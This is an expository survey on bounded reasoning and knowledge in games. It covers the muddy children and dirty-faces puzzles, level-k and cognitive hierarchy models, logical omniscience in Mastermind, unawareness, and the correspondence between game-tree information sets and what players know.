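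Ann therefore needs only the faces in front of her, the latest answers and the round number. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, checked this with software. They gave each child the instruction "say yes if you know whether you are muddy" and had the software work out what the child would do in every situation. Children who kept only the time and their current observations behaved exactly like children with perfect recall. For a puzzle with ten children, the computation took 57 seconds, compared with 1,240 seconds under perfect recall.

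If the father stops asking as soon as any child says yes, Ann does not even need the latest answers. When he asks a third time, she can infer that no child said yes in the first two rounds.

Now suppose that Ann does not know the number of the round either. She sees two muddy faces and has just heard everyone say no. This could be the end of round 1 with two muddy children, or the end of round 1 or round 2 with three. She cannot exclude the first possibility, so she does not know whether she is muddy. Even if Bob and Cath can count and say yes in round 3, she cannot distinguish this from the yes they would have said in round 2 if she were clean. (With only two muddy children, she needs no count. Once she has heard any silence at all, she knows that she is muddy.)

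A child can get stuck in this way without forgetting what any of the answers were. The computer scientists' definition of perfect recall ignores consecutive repetitions, so two identical silences count as one. Ann therefore has perfect recall in this sense even though she fails.

Older versions of the puzzle had no rounds. In a version Maurice Kraitchik published in 1942, three philosophers with painted faces laugh at one another until one of them realises that his own face is painted. Van Ditmarsch asks why the other two, who are equally good at logic, do not stop laughing as well, and in what order they should stop. The father's repeated question removes this difficulty by giving the children a shared count of rounds.

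A child can also succeed in the muddy children puzzle without any nested reasoning. An older sibling could teach Ann to count the muddy faces she sees, wait for that many rounds of silence and then say yes. This rule always works in a group of perfect reasoners, so a correct answer does not prove that a child has thought about what others think.

### Dirty faces in the laboratory

Economists have turned the puzzle into an experiment called the dirty-faces game. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025) describes the two-player version. Each player sees whether the other's face is clean or dirty, and if at least one face is dirty, the experimenter announces this publicly. In each period, both players simultaneously choose whether to wait or claim to be dirty. They earn money for a correct claim and lose money for a false one, and the game ends as soon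 as anyone makes a claim.

Suppose both faces are dirty. Ann sees Bob's dirty face and should wait in period 1. If Bob waits too, she should claim in period 2, because he would have claimed at once if her face had been clean. Experimenters call this two steps of reasoning, since they also count the step a player needs after seeing a clean face. Their two steps therefore correspond to depth 1.

The puzzle requires the children to answer truthfully, but Bob chooses whether to claim. The rules let him wait whatever he sees, so Ann can learn from his waiting only by assuming that he wanted the money and knew how to get it. Players in Li and Wang's model would not make this strategic inference.

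Roberto Weber ran the first such experiment in 2001, and half of the Caltech students he tested failed to take two steps. Caltech selects students partly for the kind of skill the puzzle requires, so Colin Camerer regards the result as a plausible upper bound on what most people would manage in abstract games. Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan repeated the experiment in 2007 with a wider range of games and more data, and many of their subjects also failed to reason through the steps.

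A subject who fails may reason well but doubt that the partner does. Suppose that each face is dirty with probability one half, and that Ann thinks four players in ten choose at random between waiting and claiming while the rest play correctly. She sees that Bob is dirty, and both of them wait in period 1. If she is clean, the probability that Bob would have waited is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If she is dirty, it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. She is therefore 80 per cent sure that she is dirty. If a false claim loses more than four times what a correct one earns, she should wait again, but an experimenter would record a failure at the second step.

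### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models describe players who expect others to reason less than they do. The standard illustration is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player chooses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. In a large group, the guesses are:

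| Level | Expected average | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 33.33 |
| 2 | 33.33 | 22.22 |
| 3 | 22.22 | 14.81 |
| Without end | 0 | 0 |

In experiments, people's most common guesses are consistently those of levels 1 and 2, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), which uses the game to test language models.

A player's level differs from the number of times the player applies the assumption that everyone is rational. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.67, so nobody should guess higher. If everyone knows this, nobody should guess above 44.44, and another round of the same reasoning lowers the limit to 29.63. A level-2 guess of 22.22 is therefore compatible with three rounds, although the player who made it took only two steps from a random starting point.

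In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. In the level-k model, a level-3 player is certain that everyone else is at exactly level 2, which seems odd. The modeller usually chooses the proportions in the mixture from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. With an average level of 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. The player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.33 = 40, and so guesses two-thirds of that, 26.67. A level-3 player guesses about 23.9, far above the 14.81 of the level-k model. Even players at the highest levels guess above 22, because they always allow for people who choose at random.

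Lin applies this model to the dirty-faces game. A level-1 Ann thinks that Bob chooses at random, so she learns nothing when he waits. At higher levels, each time Bob waits, Ann becomes more confident that she is dirty, because he seems less likely to be choosing at random. But if he is choosing at random, he might end the game at any moment, and later payments are worth less. The best time for Ann to claim that she is dirty therefore depends on her level and the payoffs.

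Unlike standard theory, the model predicts that behaviour can depend on whether players decide period by period or choose a complete plan in advance. Lin had some subjects play each way. In a game of two periods, the possible plans are to claim in the first, to claim in the second if the game gets that far, or never to claim. A random player who decides period by period waits in period 1 half the time, but one who picks a plan at random waits two-thirds of the time. When players choose plans, the other player's waiting is therefore weaker evidence that Ann is dirty. In the example with four random players in ten, she would be only 76 per cent sure, instead of 80.

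Standard equilibrium theory predicts the same behaviour in both versions, but the behaviour of Lin's subjects differed significantly between the two versions, as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. The model also fitted the data much better than two alternatives, one in which players make random errors and one in which they fail to see how other people's actions depend on what those people know.

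### Unable to go further, or expecting others to stop

Two people might guess 22 in a beauty contest for different reasons. One cannot reason any further. The other could reason all the way to 0 but expects most people to guess 33, which makes 22 the right answer.

In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) separate these cases by giving each player two numbers. The level, k, only labels what the player believes about the opponent's level. The order of reasoning, n, counts how many steps the player takes in working out the consequences of rationality. At n = 1 the player chooses a best reply to some belief about the opponent, at n = 2 the player also believes that the opponent does so, and so on. Players in the model can reason without limit, but a modeller can represent a real limit on a player's reasoning by capping n.

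Liu and Ziegler's new concept, downward rationalizability, assumes only that a player of level k believes the opponent's level is lower than k. It doesn't restrict how likely the player thinks each lower level is. Liu and Ziegler prove that if a level-0 player could behave in any way, the actions a player at any higher level might choose are exactly those that are best replies to some belief about the opponent's choice. This holds even for a level-7 player, who may believe that the opponent is at level 0 and so might do anything.

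For example, in the simultaneous game with columns A to D and rows e to h, common belief in rationality leaves only A, B, e and f, while downward rationalizability rules out only h, which is worse than g against every column. Liu and Ziegler call their theorem essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists. Without an assumption about what level-0 players do, an experimenter cannot infer from such a choice that someone has a high level.

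The usual level-k model makes two stronger assumptions. It specifies how level-0 players behave, and it assumes that a level-k player is certain the opponent's level is exactly k − 1. Liu and Ziegler show that this yields the usual predictions only if n, the number of orders of reasoning the player can carry out, is at least k. In the beauty contest, for example, a level-3 player has to work out the guesses of levels 1 and 2 to arrive at 14.81. If the player can manage only two orders of reasoning, the label "level 3" does not narrow the prediction, and the model allows any guess up to about 44. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the prediction is even less precise when the player's reasoning is too limited.

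In *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (2024), Shuige Liu showed that players who can reason without limit make the same choices as cognitive hierarchy players in almost all simultaneous games, given suitable beliefs. A level-k player who can reason without limit still stops after at most k steps because further steps would change nothing. One step is enough in a two-person beauty contest, where the lower number always wins, so every player above level 0 guesses 0. Liu concludes that one cannot tell from observed choices whether a player's hierarchy of beliefs is limited or unlimited.

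### Experiments that separate ability from belief

This conclusion applies to choices in a given game with given beliefs. An experimenter can learn more by changing what subjects have reason to believe about their opponents and seeing whether the subjects' choices change. Subjects should then reason further unless they had already reached their limit.

The simplest method is to tell subjects that they face stronger opponents. Jin's *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (2018) reviews several such experiments, whose results were mixed. In repeated beauty contests, for instance, David Gill and Victoria Prowse found that subjects with high cognitive ability adjusted to the ability of their opponents, while those with lower ability did not. But subjects may interpret "your opponent is experienced" in different ways, so Jin changed the order of play instead.

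Jin's experiment uses ring games, which Terri Kneeland introduced in 2015. Four players stand in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player. Player 4 has one option that is best whatever anyone else does. Each subject takes every position in two games that differ only in the labels of player 4's options. These are the choices that the reasoning leads to:

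| Position | What the player must work out | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | Nothing about the others | b | c |
| Player 3 | Player 4's choice | c | b |
| Player 2 | Player 3's reply to player 4 | c | a |
| Player 1 | Player 2's reply to player 3's reply | b | a |

The payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 do not change between the two games, so these players have a reason to change their choice only if they follow the chain to player 4. A subject who does this in position 3 but not in position 2 behaves like a level-2 player.

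To find out why the subject stops there, Jin let player 3 move last, after seeing player 4's choice, so the subject in position 2 no longer had to wonder whether player 3 would think about player 4. A level-2 subject already expects others to respond sensibly to what they see, so Jin attributes a failure in this version to limited ability. Jin tested the level-3 subjects in position 1 with a similar game in which player 2 moved last.

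Of the 179 subjects whose choices Jin could analyse, 50 behaved like level-2 players and 39 like level-3 players. Among the level-2 subjects, 21 had reached the limit of their ability and 21 could have reasoned further but did not because of their beliefs. Among the level-3 subjects, the numbers were 20 and 15. The rest fit neither description.

A separate test of cognitive reflection supports the division at level 2, where subjects who could reason further but didn't scored much better than those at their limit. The difference was not significant among subjects at level 3 or higher. Jin's method may also miss some people with limited ability, because working out how player 3 will react to a visible choice is easier than imagining how player 3 thinks about a hidden one. Some subjects who passed might be unable to reason about the hidden choice.

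Researchers can also test this with computer opponents, because they can tell subjects exactly how the opponents will play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 subjects played a beauty contest against nine computer players that they knew would choose at random. Finding the best reply requires only one step of reasoning, and 59 subjects gave it. The other 13 did not, and uncertainty about how sophisticated their opponents were cannot explain why.

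Players fail more often in the dirty-faces game, which is harder. Lin cites experiments by Grehl and Tutić in 2015 and by Chen and colleagues in 2024 in which subjects still failed when their partners were fully rational robots. Doubt about the partner's rationality cannot explain this unless the subjects disbelieved what the experimenter told them. Together with Jin's results, these experiments are strong evidence that many people can take only a limited number of steps. But beliefs about others also matter. Fong reports in a thesis that people's depth of reasoning varied less from game to game against robots than against other people, as one would expect if some of the variation came from changing expectations of human opponents.

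## Players who do not draw every logical consequence

People can also reason through only a limited number of steps when a problem involves nobody else. Someone stuck on a sudoku has all the information needed to finish it, and in a possible-worlds model they would already know the solution. Logicians call this feature logical omniscience, meaning that players know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know. Hintikka himself pointed out the problem in 1962.

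It follows from the definition of knowledge in two lines:

- A logical truth is true in every situation, so it is true in every situation that the player cannot rule out.
- If the player knows p, then p is true in all the situations the player cannot rule out, and if p logically implies q, so is q.

In Li and Wang's proof system, the rule NECK lets one put Kᵢ in front of anything provable, and the axiom DISTK is Kᵢ(p → q) → (Kᵢp → Kᵢq). If p → q is provable, NECK gives Kᵢ(p → q), and DISTK then gives Kᵢp → Kᵢq. To model a weaker reasoner, one has to change the definition of knowledge. Deleting the rule and the axiom would not be enough, because the definition makes both correct.

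*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) stresses that logical omniscience takes several forms. In one form, for example, players know everything logically equivalent to something they know, and in another they know "p and q" whenever they know p and know q. A change to the model may remove one form but not another.

### A code that the clues already determine

In the board game Mastermind, a codemaker hides a row of coloured pegs and a codebreaker tries to guess it. The codemaker rates each guess by announcing how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place, but not which ones. In Li and Wang's framework, the possible codes make up the initial uncertainty and the ratings are game information. The update cuts the codebreaker's links to every code that would have given the guess a different rating, so the codebreaker knows the code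 as soon as only one fits the ratings.

Standard Mastermind, with four pegs and six colours, has 1,296 possible codes, and a computer can check them all. With 40 pegs and two colours there are more than a trillion. Viglietta (2011), in *Hardness of Mastermind*, proved that deciding whether more than one code fits the ratings so far is NP-complete, even with two colours and even for someone who already has one code that fits. Finding the code is also hard for a codebreaker who knows that only one fits. An earlier paper, *Mastermind is NP-Complete*, showed that deciding whether any code fits is hard, but in a real game the answer is always yes, because the secret code fits. Codebreakers do face Viglietta's two problems, and the possible-worlds model assumes that they solve them instantly.

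These results concern the worst cases, and a codebreaker can often avoid them by making guesses that are easier to reason about. With black and white pegs, one can guess all white and then, in each later guess, make a single peg black. The number of correct pegs goes up by one if that peg should be black and down by one if it should be white. This takes about 40 guesses for a 40-peg code, but each deduction is trivial. Cleverer guesses may each reveal more information but require harder reasoning. A player who reasons poorly can therefore make up for it by observing more, if the rules allow enough guesses.

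Viglietta also suggests a variant in which the codemaker may change the secret code, provided that the new code fits all the ratings given so far. Deciding whether another such code exists is again NP-complete. Li and Wang's players always know which moves are available, because the game information lists them. But a real codemaker in this variant could know the rules and remember every rating without knowing whether a second legal move exists.

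### Changing what counts as knowledge

The repairs are easier to compare on a smaller puzzle. In *Predicting Cognitive Difficulty of the Deductive Mastermind Game with Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Zhao, van de Pol and colleagues (2018) study a version of Mastermind for schoolchildren. The code is a row of flowers, and the player receives all the clues at once. Each clue shows a guess and its marks. Green means a flower is in the right place, orange that it belongs in another place, and red that it is not in the code. The marks do not show which flower they refer to.

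Suppose that the code has two places, each holding a rose, a daisy or a tulip, and that a flower may appear twice. There are nine codes and two clues:

| Clue | Guess | Marks | Codes that fit this clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rose, daisy | Green, red | Rose–rose, rose–tulip, daisy–daisy, tulip–daisy |
| 2 | Rose, tulip | Orange, red | Daisy–rose, tulip–daisy |

Only tulip–daisy fits both clues, so an omniscient player knows the code on reading them.

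In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed several logics for people and machines that do not draw every logical consequence of what they believe. One of these logics requires a person to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. In the general form of this approach, each player has a set of statements they are aware of. The possible-worlds definition describes only implicit knowledge, and a player explicitly knows a statement if they know it implicitly and are aware of it.

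In the flower example, limiting only which concepts a player is aware of does not block the deduction. The clues mention all three flowers and both places, so a player who has read them has every concept needed and would still know the code at once. To block the deduction, the modeller has to leave particular statements, such as "the second flower is a daisy", out of the player's awareness set, even though the player understands every word of them. Because the set can be anything, this method can represent any failure to draw a conclusion, but it does not explain the failure, since the set need not depend on how hard the conclusion is to reach.

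Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics treats a person as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. Suppose a player thinks about two clues separately and never combines them. Clue 1 is that the rose is first or the daisy is second, and clue 2 is that the rose is not first. Together these imply that the daisy is second. But clue 1 alone allows rose–rose, and clue 2 alone allows daisy–rose, so the player does not know that the daisy is second. This seems a realistic mistake. However, the player is still omniscient within each cluster, and would immediately draw every consequence of a single clue, however complex.

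A modeller can also start by giving each player a set of statements, called a belief base. The player explicitly believes these statements and implicitly believes whatever follows from them. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute a player's awareness from the belief base, so the modeller doesn't have to specify it separately. Their logic also includes an operation that privately adds a belief to one player's belief base.

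### One inference at a time

With a stock of statements, a modeller can charge for inference by letting the player add one conclusion per step. In the flower puzzle, this might go as follows:

| Step | New in the stock | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both clues | Given |
| 1 | The rose is not first | Clue 2 has no green mark |
| 2 | The daisy is second | Clue 1 has a green mark, so the rose is first or the daisy is second |
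| 3 | The tulip is first | Clue 2 has an orange mark, so the rose is second or the tulip is first |

The player learns the second flower at step 2 and the whole code at step 3. A player who must answer after two steps has not yet excluded daisy–daisy, although it contradicts clue 2. Ordinary links cannot represent this state of mind, because clue 2 is false in every possible situation where the code is daisy–daisy. Some logicians therefore add "impossible worlds", which contain contradictions that the player has not noticed.

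A weaker principle then replaces omniscience. A player who knows p and knows that p implies q can come to know q, given time to think. Ho Ngoc Duc described such people in the title of a 1997 paper as "rational, but not logically omniscient".

The number of steps depends on what counts as one step. For example, step 3 in the table also relies on the unstated fact that two flowers cannot occupy the same place. Thoft and Gierasimczuk (2019), in *Cognitive Complexity of Logical Reasoning in Games*, write out solutions to these puzzles as formal proofs. A proof of the same conclusion can be longer in one proof system than in another.

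*An analytic tableaux model for Deductive Mastermind* tests one such measure with data from Math Garden, a Dutch educational website. The measure is the number of steps needed to solve a puzzle by dividing it into cases. It was a good predictor of how difficult 321 puzzles were for more than 37,000 children aged 5 to 12.

Zhao and colleagues instead started with all possible codes and eliminated those that each clue excluded, as the product update does. They tried to predict the difficulty of 355 puzzles with two-flower codes. Basic features, such as the number of clues, explained 27 per cent of the variation. Adding the average number of codes left during the elimination raised this only to 36 per cent. When they measured the effect of each combination of marks separately, they explained 67 per cent. How quickly an ideal reasoner narrows down the codes therefore predicts difficulty poorly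 unless one also considers the kind of clue. The model that divides the puzzles into cases explained 66 per cent of the variation on the same puzzles, so one cannot tell from these figures which method the children use.

Some logics with budgets do not limit inference. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) limits evidence, so what someone can know depends on which observations fit within their budget. In Mastermind, each guess would use up part of the codebreaker's budget. This restricts the information the codebreaker gets, whereas the step-by-step approach restricts the inferences they draw from it.

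### A perfect record and an imperfect reasoner

Mastermind players hardly need to remember anything, because all the guesses and ratings stay on the board. Battigalli and Generoso's result on cumulative feedback implies that the quality of a player's memory then makes no difference, as long as the player can fully process the record, which is most of what playing Mastermind involves.

A limited reasoner also needs to remember conclusions. Suppose a player can reread the flower clues at any time but forgets each inference before making the next. This player can repeatedly work out that the rose is not first, but never reaches step 2, which uses that conclusion. A log of everything that happened in the game would not help, but writing down each conclusion would, which is why people write small numbers in the corners of sudoku squares.

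Limited inference also affects the two conditions on memory and learning in Li and Wang's model. Suppose that before seeing the marks on clue 2, a player has worked out that orange and red would mean the code is tulip–daisy. Perfect recall then requires the player to know the code as soon as those marks appear. A slow reasoner still has to combine the marks with the earlier conclusion, and so briefly violates perfect recall without having forgotten anything.

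The no miracles condition also fails if each step of thinking counts as a move that reveals nothing. Between steps 2 and 3, the player rules out daisy–daisy without seeing anything new. If a real player violates either condition, an observer cannot conclude that the player forgot something or received extra information, because the player may just have been slow to draw a conclusion.

### Moves a player has not thought of

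A player may also miss a conclusion because one of the possibilities has never occurred to them. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2026) distinguish this lack of conception from a lack of information. Each of their games has a full tree and smaller trees that leave out some moves. A player's information set may lie in one of the smaller trees, which then represents the game as the player sees it.

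Players can become aware of new moves during the game, but they never expect to. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) provides a logic for people who can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. A beginner who has only skimmed the rules of chess might be in this position.

In games with unawareness, perfect recall also requires that players never lose awareness of a move they could once consider. They can still falsely remember making a move. Suppose Ann can order a parcel from a shop. The shop sometimes sends her one before she has decided, but this possibility has never occurred to her. When she finds a parcel on her desk, she can explain it only by supposing that she ordered it, so she "remembers" an order she never placed even though she has forgotten nothing.

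Ann's false memory also breaks the equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies. Suppose she tosses a coin in advance to choose between the plans "order a parcel and keep it" and "don't order, and send back any parcel that comes". She then keeps every parcel she orders, and half of those she did not order. No behavioural strategy can do the same, because both kinds of parcel put her in the same information set, where she would have to keep them with the same probability.

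Foo and Schipper exclude such cases with a condition called nondelusion, which requires the player's information set to contain a copy of the point the game has actually reached. Ann's information set violates it because her tree contains no unrequested parcel. They prove that, under this condition, perfect recall again guarantees that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy.

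Kuhn also proved the converse for ordinary games, that a player has perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. In games with unawareness, the converse can fail even without delusions. Foo and Schipper recover it by requiring a player's awareness to stay constant along each path of play. This is a strong restriction, since it excludes games in which a player discovers a new move during play.

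### Red hats in the laboratory

In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2016) tested 249 people, mostly students in Adelaide, on a version of the muddy children puzzle with red and white hats. Each subject played with three computer players, knowing that at least one hat was red and that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. In each round, the subject and the computers answered "red", "white" or "I cannot possibly know". Subjects had no reason to doubt the computers' logic or to care about the computers' earnings, and they could see every previous answer.

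A subject who sees m red hats needs m + 1 steps, counting the one needed when all the other hats are white. The table shows how often subjects solved the puzzles.

| Steps needed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 40% |

Subjects therefore failed most of the harder puzzles despite having a complete record. They had good reason to try, because those who played fourteen puzzles started with 35 Australian dollars and lost 2.50 for each one they got wrong.

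They still did much better than people playing with other people. In an earlier experiment by Bayer and Chan with human partners, agreement with the correct solution was 92, 40 and 19 per cent for one, two and three steps, even in the version of the game with higher success rates. Bayer and Renou conclude that many of the earlier failures may have come from doubts about other players. This is plausible, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

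The difference between three and four steps is small, and subjects who solved the three-step puzzles tended to solve the four-step ones too. Bayer and Renou suggest that these subjects had understood the general principle. Someone who understands it no longer has to work through the steps one by one, so a logic that assigns the same effort to every step would overestimate the effort needed for the longer puzzles.

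The puzzle measures both deduction and reasoning about what the computers can work out. Bayer and Renou did not tell subjects that the computers assumed the subjects' answers were correct. This could have confused subjects with red hats, because the computers' answers gave them no sign of this assumption before they had to decide. But among the 129 subjects who played only one puzzle, those with red hats did not do significantly worse than those with white ones.

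Another 90 subjects played a series of seven puzzles twice. They did better the second time even if nobody told them whether their answers were right, which Bayer and Renou attribute largely to introspection. However, each puzzle ended after a wrong answer, so a subject who said "I cannot possibly know" and saw the puzzle end could infer that it had been possible to work out the answer. Among subjects without feedback, those who had made this mistake solved the same puzzle the second time in 19 of 40 cases. Those who had named the wrong colour got no such hint, because naming a colour ended the puzzle whether it was right or wrong, and they solved it in only 10 of 49 cases.

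## When the information sets in the tree match what players know

A subject who misses a deduction in the red-hat experiment knows less than an ideal reasoner with the same information. An ideal reasoner can also know more than the information sets in a game tree show, because the sets may record only what the rules tell a player, while the player also watches and remembers. Game theorists use the same sets to represent both what the rules tell players and what players know, and this usually causes no problems. Li and Wang, and separately Battigalli and Generoso, proved theorems that help explain why.

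### Perfect information

The simplest case is a game in which the rules give each player enough information to distinguish every state from every other. Li and Wang call this perfect information. Their definition is stricter than the textbook one, which concerns only the player whose turn it is. Suppose player 1 makes two moves and the game ends without player 2 ever moving. This game has perfect information by the textbook definition even if player 2 sees nothing, whereas Li and Wang's definition requires that player 2 also be able to distinguish the states.

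Under the stricter definition, a game and its run model satisfy the same statements, whatever the players observe. The update links two situations only if the player receives the same game information in both, which here means that both are at the same game state. Two situations at the same state then agree on every statement in Li and Wang's language:

- They agree on game information, which depends only on the state.
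- They agree on what would be true after a move, because the same moves are available and lead to the same states.
- They agree on what players know. Every situation a player cannot rule out is at the actual state, so the player knows p exactly when p is true.

A player who never looks at the board therefore loses nothing, since the rules report the position anyway.

The run model may still contain uncertainty that the game does not. For example, players might take matches from a pile with either hand, while the game state records only how many matches are left and whose turn it is. If player 2 looks away, the run model links the situations in which player 1 used the left hand and the right hand. Both correspond to the same game state, and the choice of hand does not affect what happens later. Li and Wang's language cannot describe the past, so no statement in it distinguishes the run model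 from the game. If the language included "player 1 used the left hand", the two would no longer match.

### When watching adds nothing

For games with imperfect information, Li and Wang first unfold the game into a tree from one starting state, so that each node is a history of moves. They link two nodes for a player if the histories have the same length and the player received the same information under the rules after every move. They therefore assume that players remember all of this information, but leave out anything players learned by watching the moves.

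They prove that this tree and the run model have the same links exactly when the observation model is "non-informative", assuming players have perfect recall and commonly know the starting state. This means that whenever a player cannot distinguish two situations but can distinguish the moves made in them, the rules give the player different information afterwards, so the rules provide everything relevant that the player could have learned by watching.

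The proof goes through the game move by move. The tree and the run model contain the same histories, so only their links can differ. The links agree at the start, where there is only one node. Suppose they agree up to some point. In the tree, a link remains after the next move only if the player receives the same game information in both results. The run model also requires that the player be unable to tell the moves apart. If watching is non-informative, this extra requirement never removes a link, because the game information differs whenever the player can tell the moves apart. If watching is informative somewhere, the tree has a link there that the run model lacks.

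Every link in the run model is therefore also in the tree, but the tree can have links that the run model lacks. Given perfect recall and a known start, players know at least as much about the course of play as the tree indicates.

The two-move game shows what happens when each condition fails. Suppose all game information appears on the players' private screens. After player 1 picks a or b, player 1's screen shows the pick, while player 2's shows only "choose c or d". After player 2 replies, both screens show the reply. Player 2 cannot see player 1's hands. The tree and the run model both leave player 2 unsure whether player 1 picked a or b, and they agree about everything else too. Now change one thing at a time:

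- Player 2 sees player 1's pick reflected in a window. The screens are the same as before, so the tree still links a and b, but player 2 knows which one player 1 picked.
- Player 2's screen shows the pick, so the tree has no links for player 2. But the table of winners may be the usual one or its reverse, and player 2 does not know which. After a, player 2 therefore does not know whether to play c or d. The tree cannot show this, because it grows from the actual starting state and has no nodes for the other table.
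- Player 2's screen shows the pick and everyone knows the table, but player 2 has a bad memory. After the reply c, the screen shows only c, and player 2 can no longer tell "a, then c" from "b, then c". The tree separates them because the screen differed after the first move.

The reflection gives player 2 more knowledge than the tree indicates, while the unknown table and the bad memory give player 2 less. If the modeller adds a first move in which Nature picks the table, the information sets again match what the players know, provided no player sees more of Nature's move than the rules reveal.

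It also matters that player 1's screen shows player 1's own pick. Otherwise, player 1 would still know the pick from having made it, but the tree would wrongly link a and b for player 1. The theorem therefore applies only if the rules tell players about their own moves whenever the players can recognise those moves and learn something from them. In card games this often happens automatically, because the player's hand changes. Battigalli and Generoso avoid the problem by including each player's own moves in that player's stream of information.

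Even when all the conditions hold, a player who reasons from an opponent's preferences, as in the game with the $10 reward, may know more than the tree shows.

### Working backwards from the tree

Li and Wang start with rules and players and compute what the players know. Battigalli and Generoso also work in the other direction, starting with a tree and asking which rules and memories could have produced its information sets.

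If the information sets satisfy perfect recall, some set of rules produces them for players with perfect memory. In one such set of rules, each message names the player's current information set. A player with perfect memory then remembers the sequence of information sets they have passed through and their move at each. Under perfect recall, this sequence is the same at every node of an information set, so remembering it does not help the player tell the nodes apart. The converse also holds, since perfect memory always produces sets with perfect recall.

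The same information sets can also arise for players with poor memories. If each message repeats the player's whole sequence of information sets and moves, the player needs to remember only the latest message, as with the log in tournament chess. Repeating this sequence in every message always produces perfect recall, as long as the messages also show how many the player has received.

Battigalli and Generoso's remaining result is that any collection of information sets without perfect recall can arise from some combination of rules and memory, as long as the player has the same moves available throughout each set. In their 2022 proof, each message reveals the entire play, and the player then remembers it only imprecisely. This conflicts with their requirement that players remember the latest message, since that message alone would reveal everything. But the result is correct, because it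 can be proved with a simpler construction in which each message identifies the current information set and the player remembers nothing else.

They treat the absentminded driver similarly. At either exit he receives the message "You are at a crossing", and he remembers only that. If he also remembered the earlier message and his decision to drive on, he would know that he was at the second exit. The rules give him enough information to get home, so his confusion comes entirely from forgetting.

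Even if a tree satisfies perfect recall, it does not show why a player is ignorant. In the hidden two-move game, player 1 may have laid the slip of paper face down, or shown it to player 2, who has since forgotten what it said. An ordinary tree is the same in both cases because it records a player's information only at that player's own turns. But taking notes would help player 2 only in the second case. Battigalli and Generoso's framework can distinguish the cases because it also records what players learn when it is not their turn.

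In their framework, a player whose information sets violate perfect recall must have forgotten something, because the stream always includes the player's own moves. If the sets satisfy perfect recall, the player's memory could be good or bad, so we cannot predict from the tree what would happen if, say, the organiser of a chess tournament removed the log.

### A complete list of assumptions

Li and Wang also give a system of axioms and prove that it is sound and complete, meaning that for a fixed observation model, a statement in their language is provable exactly when it is true in every situation of every game.

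The axiom PR expresses perfect recall. The axiom NM, for no miracles, limits what players can learn, and so keeps strategic inferences out. Write K̂ᵢp for "player i considers p possible" and ⟨b⟩p for "move b is available and leads to p", and let o be a full description of the game information that player i receives. Then NM is

K̂ᵢ⟨b⟩(p ∧ o) → [a](o → K̂ᵢp), whenever a ↔ᵢ b.

In the hidden two-move game, for example, player 2 must still consider it possible that c wins after player 1 picks a.

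The other axioms are less controversial. Under them, for instance, players know their game information, only one player moves at a time and each move has a single result. Completeness means that any general principle true of these players follows from the axioms if the language can express it. This is a useful check on a model whose assumptions are otherwise spread over several definitions. Completeness does not cover common knowledge or what players can achieve, because the language has no operators for them.

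Li and Wang prove completeness by taking any statement that is not provable and constructing a model in which it is false. The model satisfies their six conditions for run models, so the statement is also false in the run model of some game. A common method for such systems is to rewrite every statement about what will be true after an event as a statement about the present. That method does not work here because two games can give players the same information now and differ in what a move leads to.

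### Do the layers eventually repeat?

Li and Wang end by asking whether the layers of an infinite run model must eventually repeat, ignoring differences that do not affect what players know. Repeated updates can produce cycles elsewhere in dynamic epistemic logic, and *To Be Announced* (2020) mentions unpublished work in which such updates oscillate between stable points. Cycles are not guaranteed in general, but Li and Wang hope their more restricted update might guarantee them.

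Published results on related updates do not seem to answer this question, but a small example shows that the answer is no. Ann sees how a coin has landed, and Bob does not. If it is tails, nothing happens. If it is heads, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's, and the two computers then take turns acknowledging the last message received, with one message per round. Nature may lose any message, after which no more are sent. Ann and Bob see only the messages that reach them. The game has four states: tails, a message on its way to Bob, a message on its way to Ann, and a lost message.

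After three rounds there are five possible situations:

tails – first message lost – second lost – third lost – all delivered

The links belong to Bob, Ann, Bob and Ann, in that order. Bob hears nothing if the coin is tails or the first message is lost, so he cannot tell these cases apart. Ann receives no reply if the first or second message is lost. Bob receives one message and nothing more if the second or third is lost. At the last link, Ann has received a reply but does not know whether her next message arrived.

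Each further round adds one situation to the chain, and each situation differs from all the others in what the players know. If the first message is lost, Bob considers tails possible. If the second is lost, Bob knows that it is heads, but Ann does not know that he knows. If the third is lost, Ann knows that Bob knows, but Bob does not know that she knows this. After n rounds there are n + 2 different situations, so no layer can match an earlier one.

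The proof for Ann and Bob depends on each situation being a different number of links away from tails. The growth of the chain alone would not be enough, since the added situations may agree with old ones on everything players know. In *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models* (2023), for example, a ring of four situations triples in size with every round of communication.

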